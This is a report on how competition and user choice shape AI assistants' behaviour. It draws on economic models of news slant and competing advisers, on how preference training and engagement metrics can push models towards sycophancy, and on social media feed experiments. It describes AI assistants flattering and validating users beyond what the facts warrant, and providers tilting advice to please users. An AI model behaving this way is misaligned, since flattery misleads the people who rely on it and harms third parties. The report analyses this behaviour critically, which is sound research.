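# Market incentives when users can shop for an AI's values

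## How users choose an AI's values, and how their choices reach the developer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language, on subjects from spreadsheets to divorce. They differ in behaviour as well as skill. Some praise a weak business plan that others criticise, and some write erotic fiction on request while others decline. On abortion or immigration, one may lean towards a party while another only lays out the positions. Developers shape this behaviour through training and written instructions. A user who dislikes the result can switch to a rival, change a setting, or find a version that somebody else has altered. Companies therefore compete on how their assistants treat users, along with price and ability.

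In this report, an AI system's *value configuration* means the settled way it handles disagreement, refusal, moral questions and politics, as users experience it. The term refers only to behaviour, whether or not the system has values of its own.

Three AI assistants that might give the same answer to an algebra problem can respond differently to a request for personal advice. Suppose a woman writes that a friend missed her birthday dinner, that she then complained about the friend in a group chat they share with six other people, and that the friend has stopped replying. She asks whether she was right to speak up. A flattering assistant tells her that her hurt is valid, that real friends turn up, and that the silence proves her point. A blunt assistant replies that missing the dinner was careless, that shaming the friend in front of six people was worse, and that she should apologise for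 it before she raises the dinner again. A third assistant declines to advise on personal relationships and suggests a counsellor.

The flattering reply is a case of *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes work at MIT that separates a numerical form, where the model moves a factual answer closer to what the user already believes, from a verbal form, which consists of praise and a reassuring tone and can accompany a sound answer. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, the production of claims with no basis in reality, because a sycophantic answer can be true. They also distinguish it from empathy, which involves understanding the other person's standpoint. The blunt assistant could open with a kind sentence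 about the missed dinner without becoming more sycophantic. They add that a human flatterer usually wants something, whereas an AI system flatters because its training and design favoured agreement. Any motive would lie with the developer and its customers.

Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude is sycophantic by running an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, and kept praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted in May 2026 by Willison, a software developer and blogger. This evidence is not ideal, because Anthropic was grading its own product with its own software and what counts as proportionate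 praise is a judgment call. Still, both high figures come from subjects where nobody can look up the right answer.

### Three levels of choice

People choose between providers when they switch from one company's assistant to another's, or when they keep both but take certain questions to only one. The *switching cost* is what a user loses by moving, such as stored history, habits and the unused part of a subscription. This cost can be large for businesses. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on performance tests at six to twelve months. It argues that switching costs do not fade in the same way, because customers have built Claude's coding tool deep into their software pipelines and compliance rules. Someone with a free personal account can open a rival assistant in another browser tab, though their saved conversations don't move with them.

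People who choose between settings stay with one product and change how it behaves. As LaMontagne notes, users still do much of this themselves by writing directions into a prompt, though some companies now offer a menu of personalities. Changing settings takes the user almost no effort, and the company keeps the customer.

At the remaining level, users choose among third-party versions of a model. Many firms build products on a developer's model, pay for what they use, and add their own instructions. The same model can therefore be a stern tutor in one app and a doting companion in another. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the equipment can then retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals, and share the result.

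Of these, the choice between providers leaves the clearest public record. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 2026. Alphabet announced in October that Google's assistant had passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Claude had about 245 million monthly users in May. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) cites this estimate, warns that estimates vary widely, and adds that growth has stalled at Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. Meta's Muse, an AI agent launched in August, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

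These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and the same person can be counted in all of them. Market shares vary even more with the measure. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the market for AI-assistant apps in May, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of over 81% of all web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. People do switch assistants, or at least use more than one. Claude's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October, according to Similarweb data cited by International Business Times. But such data don't show why people switch. Gemini comes with Android phones, Gmail and Google Search, and many people pick an assistant because it codes well or because their employer pays for it. Buyers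 get an AI's values as one part of a bundle, so a company's market share is weak evidence that people like its values.

### From a choice to a changed model

These choices change a model only if the developer notices them and acts on them. The developer can notice them in several ways.

Users' choices reach the developer most plainly through revenue. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users. Its advertising trial had reached an annual rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks, and business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue. Anthropic has no advertising income. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) traces the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 to subscriptions and metered use of its models. In principle, these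 arrangements reward different conduct. Advertising income grows with users' attention. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer talks, and long conversations use more of the company's computing power, so the company benefits from renewals rather than longer use. Metered income grows with the amount of work customers send, and a business that uses the models for coding will notice if the code fails.

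Revenue arrives late and for mixed reasons, so companies also judge a product by *engagement metrics*, which are measures of use such as return visits, time spent or thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI listed time spent, four times that of the next largest AI app, among its signs of momentum. Another metric is retention, the share of new users who are still around after some period. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six-month retention for Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%. Better answers would produce a rise like that, but more agreeable ones might too, and the rise pleases investors whatever its cause.

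Companies run A/B tests to learn which version of a product does better on such measures. They give a new version to a random group of users, leave the others with the old one, and compare. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. A candidate model first goes through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff experts, and safety checks. A small number of users then receive it, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

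A company that tries many candidates and keeps the ones people return to can push its product towards flattery, even if nobody trains a model on the results. If usefulness and flattery both bring people back, the company can't tell which is responsible unless somebody measures flattery separately.

User reactions can also enter the training. According to OpenAI, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them with a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals in an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In its first notice on the episode, reproduced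 in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The general name for this is *preference training*: adjusting a model so that it gives more of the answers that people or automated raters scored higher. A little algebra explains why it can exaggerate what raters like. In a common version, developers first build a separate model that gives every answer a score *r*, and they fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

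P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters prefer a validating answer to a frank one 55 times in 100. The gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers next train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The mathematically best policy multiplies the original likelihood of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the two answers started out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant gives the validating answer 88% of the time. With β at 1, it would reproduce the raters' 55–45 split, and any lower value would enlarge the majority. A separate reward for accuracy or candour can cancel a gap this small, so the weights that a developer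 gives its various signals matter a great deal.

Public leaderboards make a similar calculation and publish the results. On the best known, which began as Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into a ranking. Developers advertise high rankings and customers consult them, which gives developers a reason to train models to suit voters' tastes. Voters judge an answer within minutes of reading it, but whether its advice was good usually becomes clear only later, if at all.

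The pressure on a developer depends on the level at which users choose. A user who leaves for a rival takes away income but seldom says why. If the user instead picks a blunter personality from a menu, the developer keeps the income and learns fairly precisely what the user wanted. When another firm has built an app on the model, users' preferences reach the developer through how much that firm spends on the model. When people download published weights and modify them on their own computers, the developer may get neither payment nor ratings, and will learn of the demand mostly through download counts and gossip.

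### What a choice leaves out

All these channels carry *revealed preference*, what people's choices show they want, but much less *considered preference*, what people say they want when they reflect on it. The woman with the silent friend may give the flattering answer a thumbs-up tonight, then say next week, when asked what she wants from an assistant, that it should tell her when she is in the wrong. Her second answer isn't obviously the truer one, since people say high-minded things in surveys. But a company that looks only at ratings and return visits will never learn that the two answers conflict.

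Buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Economists call these *credence goods*. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples, and honest advice is often one too. If the woman follows the flattering answer and the friendship ends, she does not get to see what an apology would have done, and she may well conclude that the assistant was right about her friend's character. By contrast, a customer can tell when code doesn't run and can take the work elsewhere. Market pressure depends on buyers leaving products that disappoint them, so it should be weakest for the personal and political questions where value configurations differ most. Outside testers can partly make up for this by checking many answers that no single user could check, provided that buyers pay attention to the findings.

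A user's choice of AI system can also harm people who did not choose it, which economists call an *externality*. A flattering answer that hardens a user's quarrel with a friend harms the friend, and a system that helps someone make a sexual image of a classmate harms the classmate. Even a perfectly informed user who is content with the assistant on reflection might not consider these harms when choosing it.

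Competition over value configurations could reward companies for serving users well. If people notice often enough when an assistant has misled them, or listen to reviewers who notice, companies whose assistants give honest advice and refuse only what they should will gain customers. Competition could instead reward flattery, if people respond to what pleases them at the moment and cannot check the rest. A company that holds back would then lose ratings and users to one that does not, and all the main products would drift towards flattery. Competition may also divide users. People disagree about politics, sex and how much comfort they want from a machine, so companies could find it more profitable to specialise, or to give each customer a different assistant, than to compete for the same middle ground. The products would then grow apart, and each group would hear more of what it already believed.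 The effect could also vary with the use, so that the same company faces pressure for accuracy from programmers and for agreement from people in the middle of a quarrel.

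## What economic models predict when advisers compete

Economists studied competition among sources of advice long before users could choose between chatbots, because newspapers raise the same problem. A newspaper depends on readers who hold opinions, can cancel at any time and mostly cannot check what they read. Whether competition for these readers makes newspapers more accurate depends on what the readers want and what they can find out.

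### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike two things: a report that departs from the evidence, because it takes effort to work out the truth, and a report that departs from what they already believe. Put the evidence *d*, the reader's belief *b* and the report *n* on a single scale, such as how well the economy is doing. The reader's displeasure is then

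X(n − d)² + F(n − b)²,

where X measures how much she minds distortion and F how much she enjoys confirmation. Displeasure is lowest where X(n − d) + F(n − b) = 0, so her favourite report is a weighted average of evidence and belief. The distance between what a source reports and what its evidence supports, in the direction of some audience's views, is its *slant*. For this report the slant is

n − d = F(b − d)/(X + F).

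If X and F are both 1, the paper's report is halfway between the evidence and the belief, so with evidence at 0 and a belief at 1, it reports 0.5. If F rises to 3, it reports 0.75, and if F is 0, it reports the evidence.

A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false by leaving out facts and quotes that point the other way. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper might run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", give only the new rate and quote a gloomy economist. Another might run "Turnaround in Sight", report only that the rate rose by just 0.2 percentage points and quote a cheerful strategist.

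When all readers share a belief, a monopoly newspaper chooses the slant they like best because they will pay the most for it. A second newspaper has to match that slant to keep any readers, and the two then undercut each other until the price falls to zero (the model has no printing costs). The slant stays the same, even if more newspapers enter.

Suppose instead that readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with X and F still at 1. A monopolist that wants to sell to everybody slants towards the middle by playing down surprising news in either direction. Two rival newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5. When the evidence is 0, they report −0.75 and 0.75, although even the most partisan readers would prefer −0.5 and 0.5.

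The papers take more extreme positions than their own readers because the distance between them keeps their prices up. A reader in the middle will switch for a small discount if the papers are similar, but needs a larger one if they are far apart. When the papers are 3 units apart and each charges 3, a small step towards the centre by the left-hand paper lowers the price it can charge by half the step and increases its readership by a sixth of the step. At a price of 3, the revenue from the extra readers offsets the loss from the lower price, so neither paper moves. If they were any closer together, both would want to move apart.

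This overshooting probably doesn't apply well to AI assistants. Most people use them for free, and if each user were worth a fixed sum in advertising, companies would have no price to protect from competition. Two rivals would then move towards the centre to gain users, as in the textbook model with fixed prices. Mullainathan and Shleifer also note that a single owner of two papers would vary them to suit readers' tastes, but not beyond the extremes of those tastes. The result for readers who share a belief seems more likely to hold when rivals offer similar free products, since it requires only that users like confirmation and that a rival can supply it.

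Some readers take both papers and end up much better informed. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning paper slant by leaving facts out, and each prints what the other omits, a reader of both gets all the facts. She gains far less if both papers slant the same way, because the more slanted one prints only facts that are also in the other. So for such a reader, disagreement among the public matters more than the number of papers. This works only if the papers start from the same facts and omit some but never invent any.

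An assistant that advises on a quarrel has only the user's account to work from. The woman from the birthday dinner could consult three assistants, but none of them would have her friend's account. If all three lean towards taking her side, she learns about as much from them as she would from the least flattering one alone.

Whether this is a market failure is debatable. Readers in the model get the slant they want at a low price, and they know on average how slanted their paper is. A critic could still call the outcome bad by giving less weight than readers do to the pleasure of having one's beliefs confirmed, or by pointing to harm to other people. A critic could also argue that people choose things they would reject on reflection, as in models of inconsistent preferences, which economists have applied mainly to social media feeds.

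### Readers who want only the truth

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro model how news can become slanted even when readers want accuracy and get no pleasure from having their views confirmed. These readers have to work out which sources are good at providing accurate news. When a source reports something a reader thinks unlikely, she has to consider that the source may be inaccurate.

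An invented example shows the size of the effect. Readers think it 70% likely that a new policy is working, and they think their newspaper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper always finds and prints the truth, while an ordinary paper's reporters are right 80% of the time. If ordinary papers print what their reporters find, an excellent paper will report success 70% of the time and an ordinary one 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). By Bayes' rule, a report of success raises readers' confidence that the paper is excellent from 50% to 53%, and a report of failure lowers it to 44%.

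Suppose an ordinary newspaper's reporters find that the policy is failing and, given everything the newspaper knows, there is a 63% chance that they are right. The newspaper would still gain nine points of reputation by announcing success. Readers would be worse off, and in equilibrium newspapers can be too, because readers come to expect the distortion and discount even honest reports.

Suppose instead that the truth always comes out later. A newspaper that was right then has a reputation of 56%, and one that was wrong has a reputation of zero, since excellent newspapers never err. An ordinary newspaper has an expected reputation of 35% if it reports failure and 20% if it reports success, so it prints what its reporters found. In this example, honest reporting gives it a better expected reputation whenever the chance that the truth comes out is above about 38%.

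Competition helps here because rivals are one way the truth comes out. A newspaper that reports a success takes a risk if an independent competitor may report next week that it was a failure, and the risk grows with the number of competitors. The competitors must be independent because an owner of several newspapers could keep them all quiet. By the same logic, slant should be small in weather forecasts, which readers can check the next day, and larger in coverage of a distant war.

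The mechanism works even when users want accuracy rather than flattery. Someone who wants accurate answers, and is fairly sure that her friend was in the wrong, has some reason to think better of an assistant that agrees with her. Her thumbs-up would be an honest judgment of the assistant's quality. A company could therefore train its model only on ratings from people who care about accuracy and still move it towards what those people already believed.

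Competition is a weak remedy for credence goods such as personal advice, because users seldom find out whether the advice was good. Asking a second assistant helps in such cases only if it has different information or makes different errors, and assistants from companies that train on similar ratings may make similar errors.

### Advisers with aims of their own

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AI providers that try to steer the user towards actions they prefer, whereas the newspapers in the models above don't care what readers do after reading. The user must choose an action, and the best one depends on facts that the providers know more about. Each provider first commits to a way of conversing, much as a company trains a model and then releases it. The user sees how all the providers behave and uses them as best she can. The paper analyses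 how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Let *u* be the user's payoff from an action, given the facts, and U₁, U₂ and so on the providers' payoffs from the same action. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's. For some weights w that are non-negative and sum to 1, and some constant c,

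|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' aims. If the condition holds, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a single perfectly aligned adviser. The authors prove this for a user who consults every provider, provided that an aligned adviser could lead her to the best action. They also prove it, without that proviso, for a user who tests all the providers and then relies on the best one.

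The motivating case is a doctor whose AI advisers are sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the rest. The advisers can tell which drug each patient needs, but the doctor cannot. The right prescription is worth 1 to everyone, and each company also gets a bonus of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. If the advice is useless, the doctor does best by giving every patient A.

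| Average payoff per patient | Honest advice | Useless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Maker of drug A | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Maker of drug B | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Without a competitor, the maker of A would give useless advice. But the maker of B triples its payoff by offering honest advice, and the doctor switches to it. The maker of A cannot win her back with advice that is worse than honest advice. The biases cancel because every prescription gives the bonus to exactly one company, so the average of the two companies' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus a constant. Here ε is zero and the doctor loses nothing, although both advisers are badly misaligned.

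The general proof works the same way. If the user were doing poorly, honest advice would raise the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs. At least one provider would then gain by giving it, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

The example's result does not carry over to flattery, because both providers gain from the same choice, as if both companies made drug A. Suppose the woman is choosing between standing firm and apologising, and standing firm is right 60% of the time. Each provider cares somewhat about her welfare but gets a bonus of 2 when she leaves feeling vindicated and stands firm. Both now have the same payoffs as the maker of A, 2.2 from honest advice and 2.6 from useless reassurance. Every weighted average of their aims still contains the full bonus, so the theorem gives her no guarantee. If both providers reassure her, neither gains by stopping, and she gets 0.6 instead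 of the 1 that honest advice would bring, even if ten more flatterers join them.

Honest advice from both providers is also an equilibrium, because a provider that turned to flattery alone would lose her to the other. But the model gives no reason to expect this equilibrium over the flattering one, which both providers would prefer. One provider with a bonus below 1, perhaps a company with a different source of income, is enough to rule out the flattering equilibrium, because it earns more from her doing the right thing than from her feeling vindicated.

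Collina and colleagues offer another reason to expect their condition to hold. Developers may be trying to serve the user's interests and making random errors, which would average out. By their formula, even a problem with two actions and two possible states needs at least 254 independent providers before a simple average is 95% certain to come within 0.1 of the user's payoff. This bound is cautious, and better-chosen weights could require fewer providers. But the market has only a handful of leading companies, and their errors aren't random if preference training pushes them all toward sycophancy.

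The paper's experiments give the convex-hull condition some support, though they don't test it against a shared bias towards flattery. One experiment gave a single OpenAI model 100 different prompts and had each version rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination of these raters had about 75% less error than the best single rater. The plain average did worse than the best single rater, which would be odd if the errors were independent and centred on the truth. In another experiment, combinations of nine language models matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. People and models differ on such questions in many directions, which makes the condition easier to meet.

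The model's strongest assumption is that the user can tell which adviser serves her best, which buyers of credence goods cannot do. If she could, even companies that wanted only to be chosen would have to be honest, and flattery would be a poor way to win customers.

### One policy for all users, or one for each

Honest advice that helps one user of an AI company's system may lead another to do something the company dislikes. *Personalization* means that a system gives users different answers based on what it knows or infers about them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares a market where providers can personalize with one where each provider must treat everyone alike, as with published weights that anyone can download.

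They construct a case in which equal treatment leaves both users ignorant. In an illustrative version, two users, Ann and Ben, each need to name a number between 1 and 100, and both providers know the right one. Naming the right number is worth 1 to a user, naming a wrong one is worth 0, and abstaining is worth 0.05, so an uninformed user abstains. The first provider gets 1/3 if Ann names the right number and 2/3 if Ben abstains. The second gets 1/3 if Ben names the right number and 2/3 if Ann abstains.

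When a provider has a single public policy, it can't inform Ann without also informing Ben. Each provider earns 2/3 from silence and only 1/3 from disclosure, so both stay silent and the users get 0.05 each. Once the providers can personalize, the first can raise its payoff to 1 by informing Ann privately, and the second has the same reason to inform Ben. Both users end up with the right number, and each provider ends up with 1/3, down from 2/3 when neither could personalize. The paper compares this to an older result about prices, in which firms that can offer each customer a private discount compete away their profits.

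In general, personalization protects each user if a provider's aims can be split into a separate part for each person, and each person's interests are close to some combination of the parts that concern her. This protection still holds when new users with awkward preferences join, even though they can ruin a good outcome under a single public policy.

The condition again fails if every provider wants every user flattered. Personalization might then make things worse. In the newspaper model, two rival assistants that knew a user's beliefs would both slant toward them by the same amount. The extreme positions would disappear, but so would the benefit of reading both, because both assistants would leave out the same information. Whether personalization helps therefore depends on whether a company uses its knowledge of the user to offer her better information than a rival does or to tell her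 what she hopes to hear.

### An adviser that cares how the user feels

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) examines that second use. The AI in the model knows more than the user about some fact that matters to her, and it cares about both accuracy and how well off she feels. This gives it a reason to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. The model has only one adviser, so competition would enter through the weight the AI puts on her feelings, which ratings and subscription renewals could plausibly raise.

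Suppose two users who both favour a tariff ask an AI assistant whether the tariff has created jobs. One knows that the assistant tends to please, and the other takes its answer at face value. The second user mistakes an answer fitted to her politics for information, and comes away more convinced that the tariff works. An equally trusting opponent of the tariff who asks the same question comes away more convinced that it doesn't. In the model, this is how political preferences influence factual beliefs and polarize them.

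A user who recognises the assistant's bias can correct for the predictable part. She still learns less than she would from an impartial adviser, because the assistant also makes its messages respond less to the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds two points of good news for supporters on a ten-point scale and moves its answer by only half a point for each point of evidence. She can remove the average error by subtracting the two points and doubling what remains. But if the assistant's wording is vague by a point either way, doubling leaves her estimate of the evidence uncertain by two points either way. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication among users can make the messages themselves worse, even as users interpret them better.

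Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so experts get better advice than the people who most need an adviser.

The model separates what a person wants to be true from what she expects to be true, while the newspaper model combines them into a single belief. Distortion matters most in this model when the two diverge, as with a supporter of the tariff who suspects that it has failed. An accommodating answer moves her away from a suspicion that may have been correct. A supporter who was already sure that the tariff worked has less to lose, though the familiar worry about echo chambers concerns people like her, whose hopes and expectations agree.

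This separation also lets outsiders test a real assistant by stating a political preference and an expectation in the prompt, varying each independently, and seeing how the answers change. According to the paper, this reveals how strongly the assistant responds to the facts, even when the tester cannot change them.

### Conditions that would tell the models apart

The models make different predictions about what happens when users can check the answers. If sources slant their answers to protect their reputations, the slant should shrink when users later learn the truth, and shrink faster when sources compete. If users enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, they may keep paying for confirmation even after learning the truth. Comparing coding help with relationship advice cannot show which model is right, because programmers both find errors quickly and have little emotional stake in the answer.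 A better test is a subject where users care about the answer and later find out whether it was right, such as whether a founder's product will sell. If assistants become franker with founders as failed launches accumulate, that would favour the reputation model. If they stay encouraging and founders keep subscribing, a taste for confirmation is the more likely explanation.

Comparing sources helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the newspaper model, it helps the few people who compare papers, while everyone else keeps reading slanted news. In the work on competing providers, it can help even a user who ends up with just one adviser, because the threat of losing her has already made that adviser honest. Researchers could ask several assistants the same question under the same user profile and check whether their errors differ or all lean towards the user. I expect the errors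 to differ more on immigration than on a birthday quarrel. Political differences between assistants may also change over time. In models of political sorting, people with different politics choose different AI systems, and each system's users can then influence its later behaviour.

Users also differ in whether they notice bias. Suppose a credible tester publishes a flattery score for every assistant, and users read it. If users wanted good advice but couldn't identify it, the flattering assistants should lose customers. If they already knew they were being flattered and liked it, market shares should hardly change. If they had mistaken flattery for information, they should start to discount what the assistant tells them, though the assistant might then adapt to their scepticism by giving them less information.

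## Social media feeds: engagement, filter bubbles and the choice of ranking

Social media companies were adjusting their feeds to users' behaviour long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Outside researchers have altered those feeds for thousands of people at a time, and in one case for millions. Their experiments provide evidence on the gap between revealed and considered preference, which the models of competing advisers mostly leave aside by taking each user's wishes as given.

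### How a feed scores a post

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. Large platforms mostly use *engagement-based ranking*. The software predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways and combines the predictions into a score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(lingering) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights w. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Facebook's ranking at first aimed for clicks, likes, comments and total time spent, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. By April 2023, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

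Suppose, with invented weights, that a feed's ranking counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like from the user and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. A stranger's post mocking her political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.52 and ranks above the photo. She may reply angrily and wish she had never seen the post, but an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, whereas a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer at least expresses approval.

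### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can harm its users in this way even while trying to please them. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host decides that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, when she was hoping somebody would take it away.

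In their model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that cares how the evening goes. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each post, there is a probability *p* that the post has gripped the impulsive self and the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. There is also a probability *q*, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. Each post is worth *v* to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Reading any post takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.

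On an average visit the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, and gains v − W from each. She then reads another p/(1 − p) posts that she doesn't want, because the impulsive self keeps scrolling, and each of these costs her W. Adding the two parts together gives

use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If her welfare would be negative, she stays away. The results below use v = 2, W = 1 and q = 1/2.

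| Chance that a post grips her (p) | Posts read per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A company that maximises use will choose 2/3, the point where the user gets nothing out of her visits. If it goes any further, she will delete the app, which will confuse managers who have seen use rise in every test.

Better posts lengthen visits too. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 1/2 to 2/3, she reads three posts and her welfare is 3. So when an A/B test shows visits growing from two posts to three, we can't tell from their length whether her welfare rose from 2 to 3 or fell from 2 to 1.

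Gripping material can also be good for the user. Suppose that the more gripping posts are also the better ones, so that v equals 2 + 2p. Her welfare then rises to 3 as p rises to one half, so over this range a company that pursues engagement also makes her better off. Beyond that point her welfare falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84, by which time she is reading more than seven posts a visit.

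These conclusions depend on Kleinberg and his co-authors' assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Their model also has only one platform. They assume that the user can predict what a visit will be worth to her. If she can, a rival with less gripping posts ought to attract her, because her reflective self decides which app to open. On social media, though, her friends would have to switch to the rival too.

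### What users say about the tweets they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

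The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, and wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. On politics, then, users' considered preference went against the ranking that their revealed preference favoured, though the gap was modest and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

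The researchers simulated a timeline ranked by what users said they wanted, picking for each user the ten most wanted tweets out of the twenty or so. This timeline was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side remained about as common as before. People's considered preferences can be one-sided too, so a company that ranked by surveys instead of engagement might supply the kind of slant that Mullainathan and Shleifer predict for newspapers.

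There may be ways to avoid this trade-off between reducing hostility and showing users more from their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a good deal and users did not see more from their own side. The trade-off may have arisen because civil tweets from opponents were scarce, as the study had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement.

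### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. This implies that the change cut use by about a fifth. Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Instagram users with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. If only one company gives up engagement ranking, it can expect to lose users' time to competitors that keep it.

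The chronological feed had mixed results for the people who got it. On Facebook, uncivil posts became 43% less common, but posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the average feed, became 69% more common. Ranking by engagement had apparently been filtering out some untrustworthy posts while showing people more uncivil ones.

Kalra (2025) made a more drastic change, replacing the ranking with randomly chosen posts in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Exposure to toxic posts, many of them hateful towards minorities, fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. Users who received random posts also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that at least part of the demand for toxic posts came from users.

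Both experiments changed everything about the feed at once, so they can't show how much of the drop in use came from losing hostile posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. Their 742 participants installed a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The extension hid anything that a classifier estimated more than three in ten people would call toxic, which was about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

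Users spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They saw 6% fewer advertisements on Twitter and spent 22% more time on other, unfiltered sites, mostly social media. The toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A platform that made its feed less toxic would therefore lose advertising income, unless advertisers paid more to appear beside less toxic posts, and part of the benefit would go to other people.

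It is harder to say whether users would be better off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. They also seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, which suggests they disliked what they had clicked on. Posts that were only profane had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than the clean versions.

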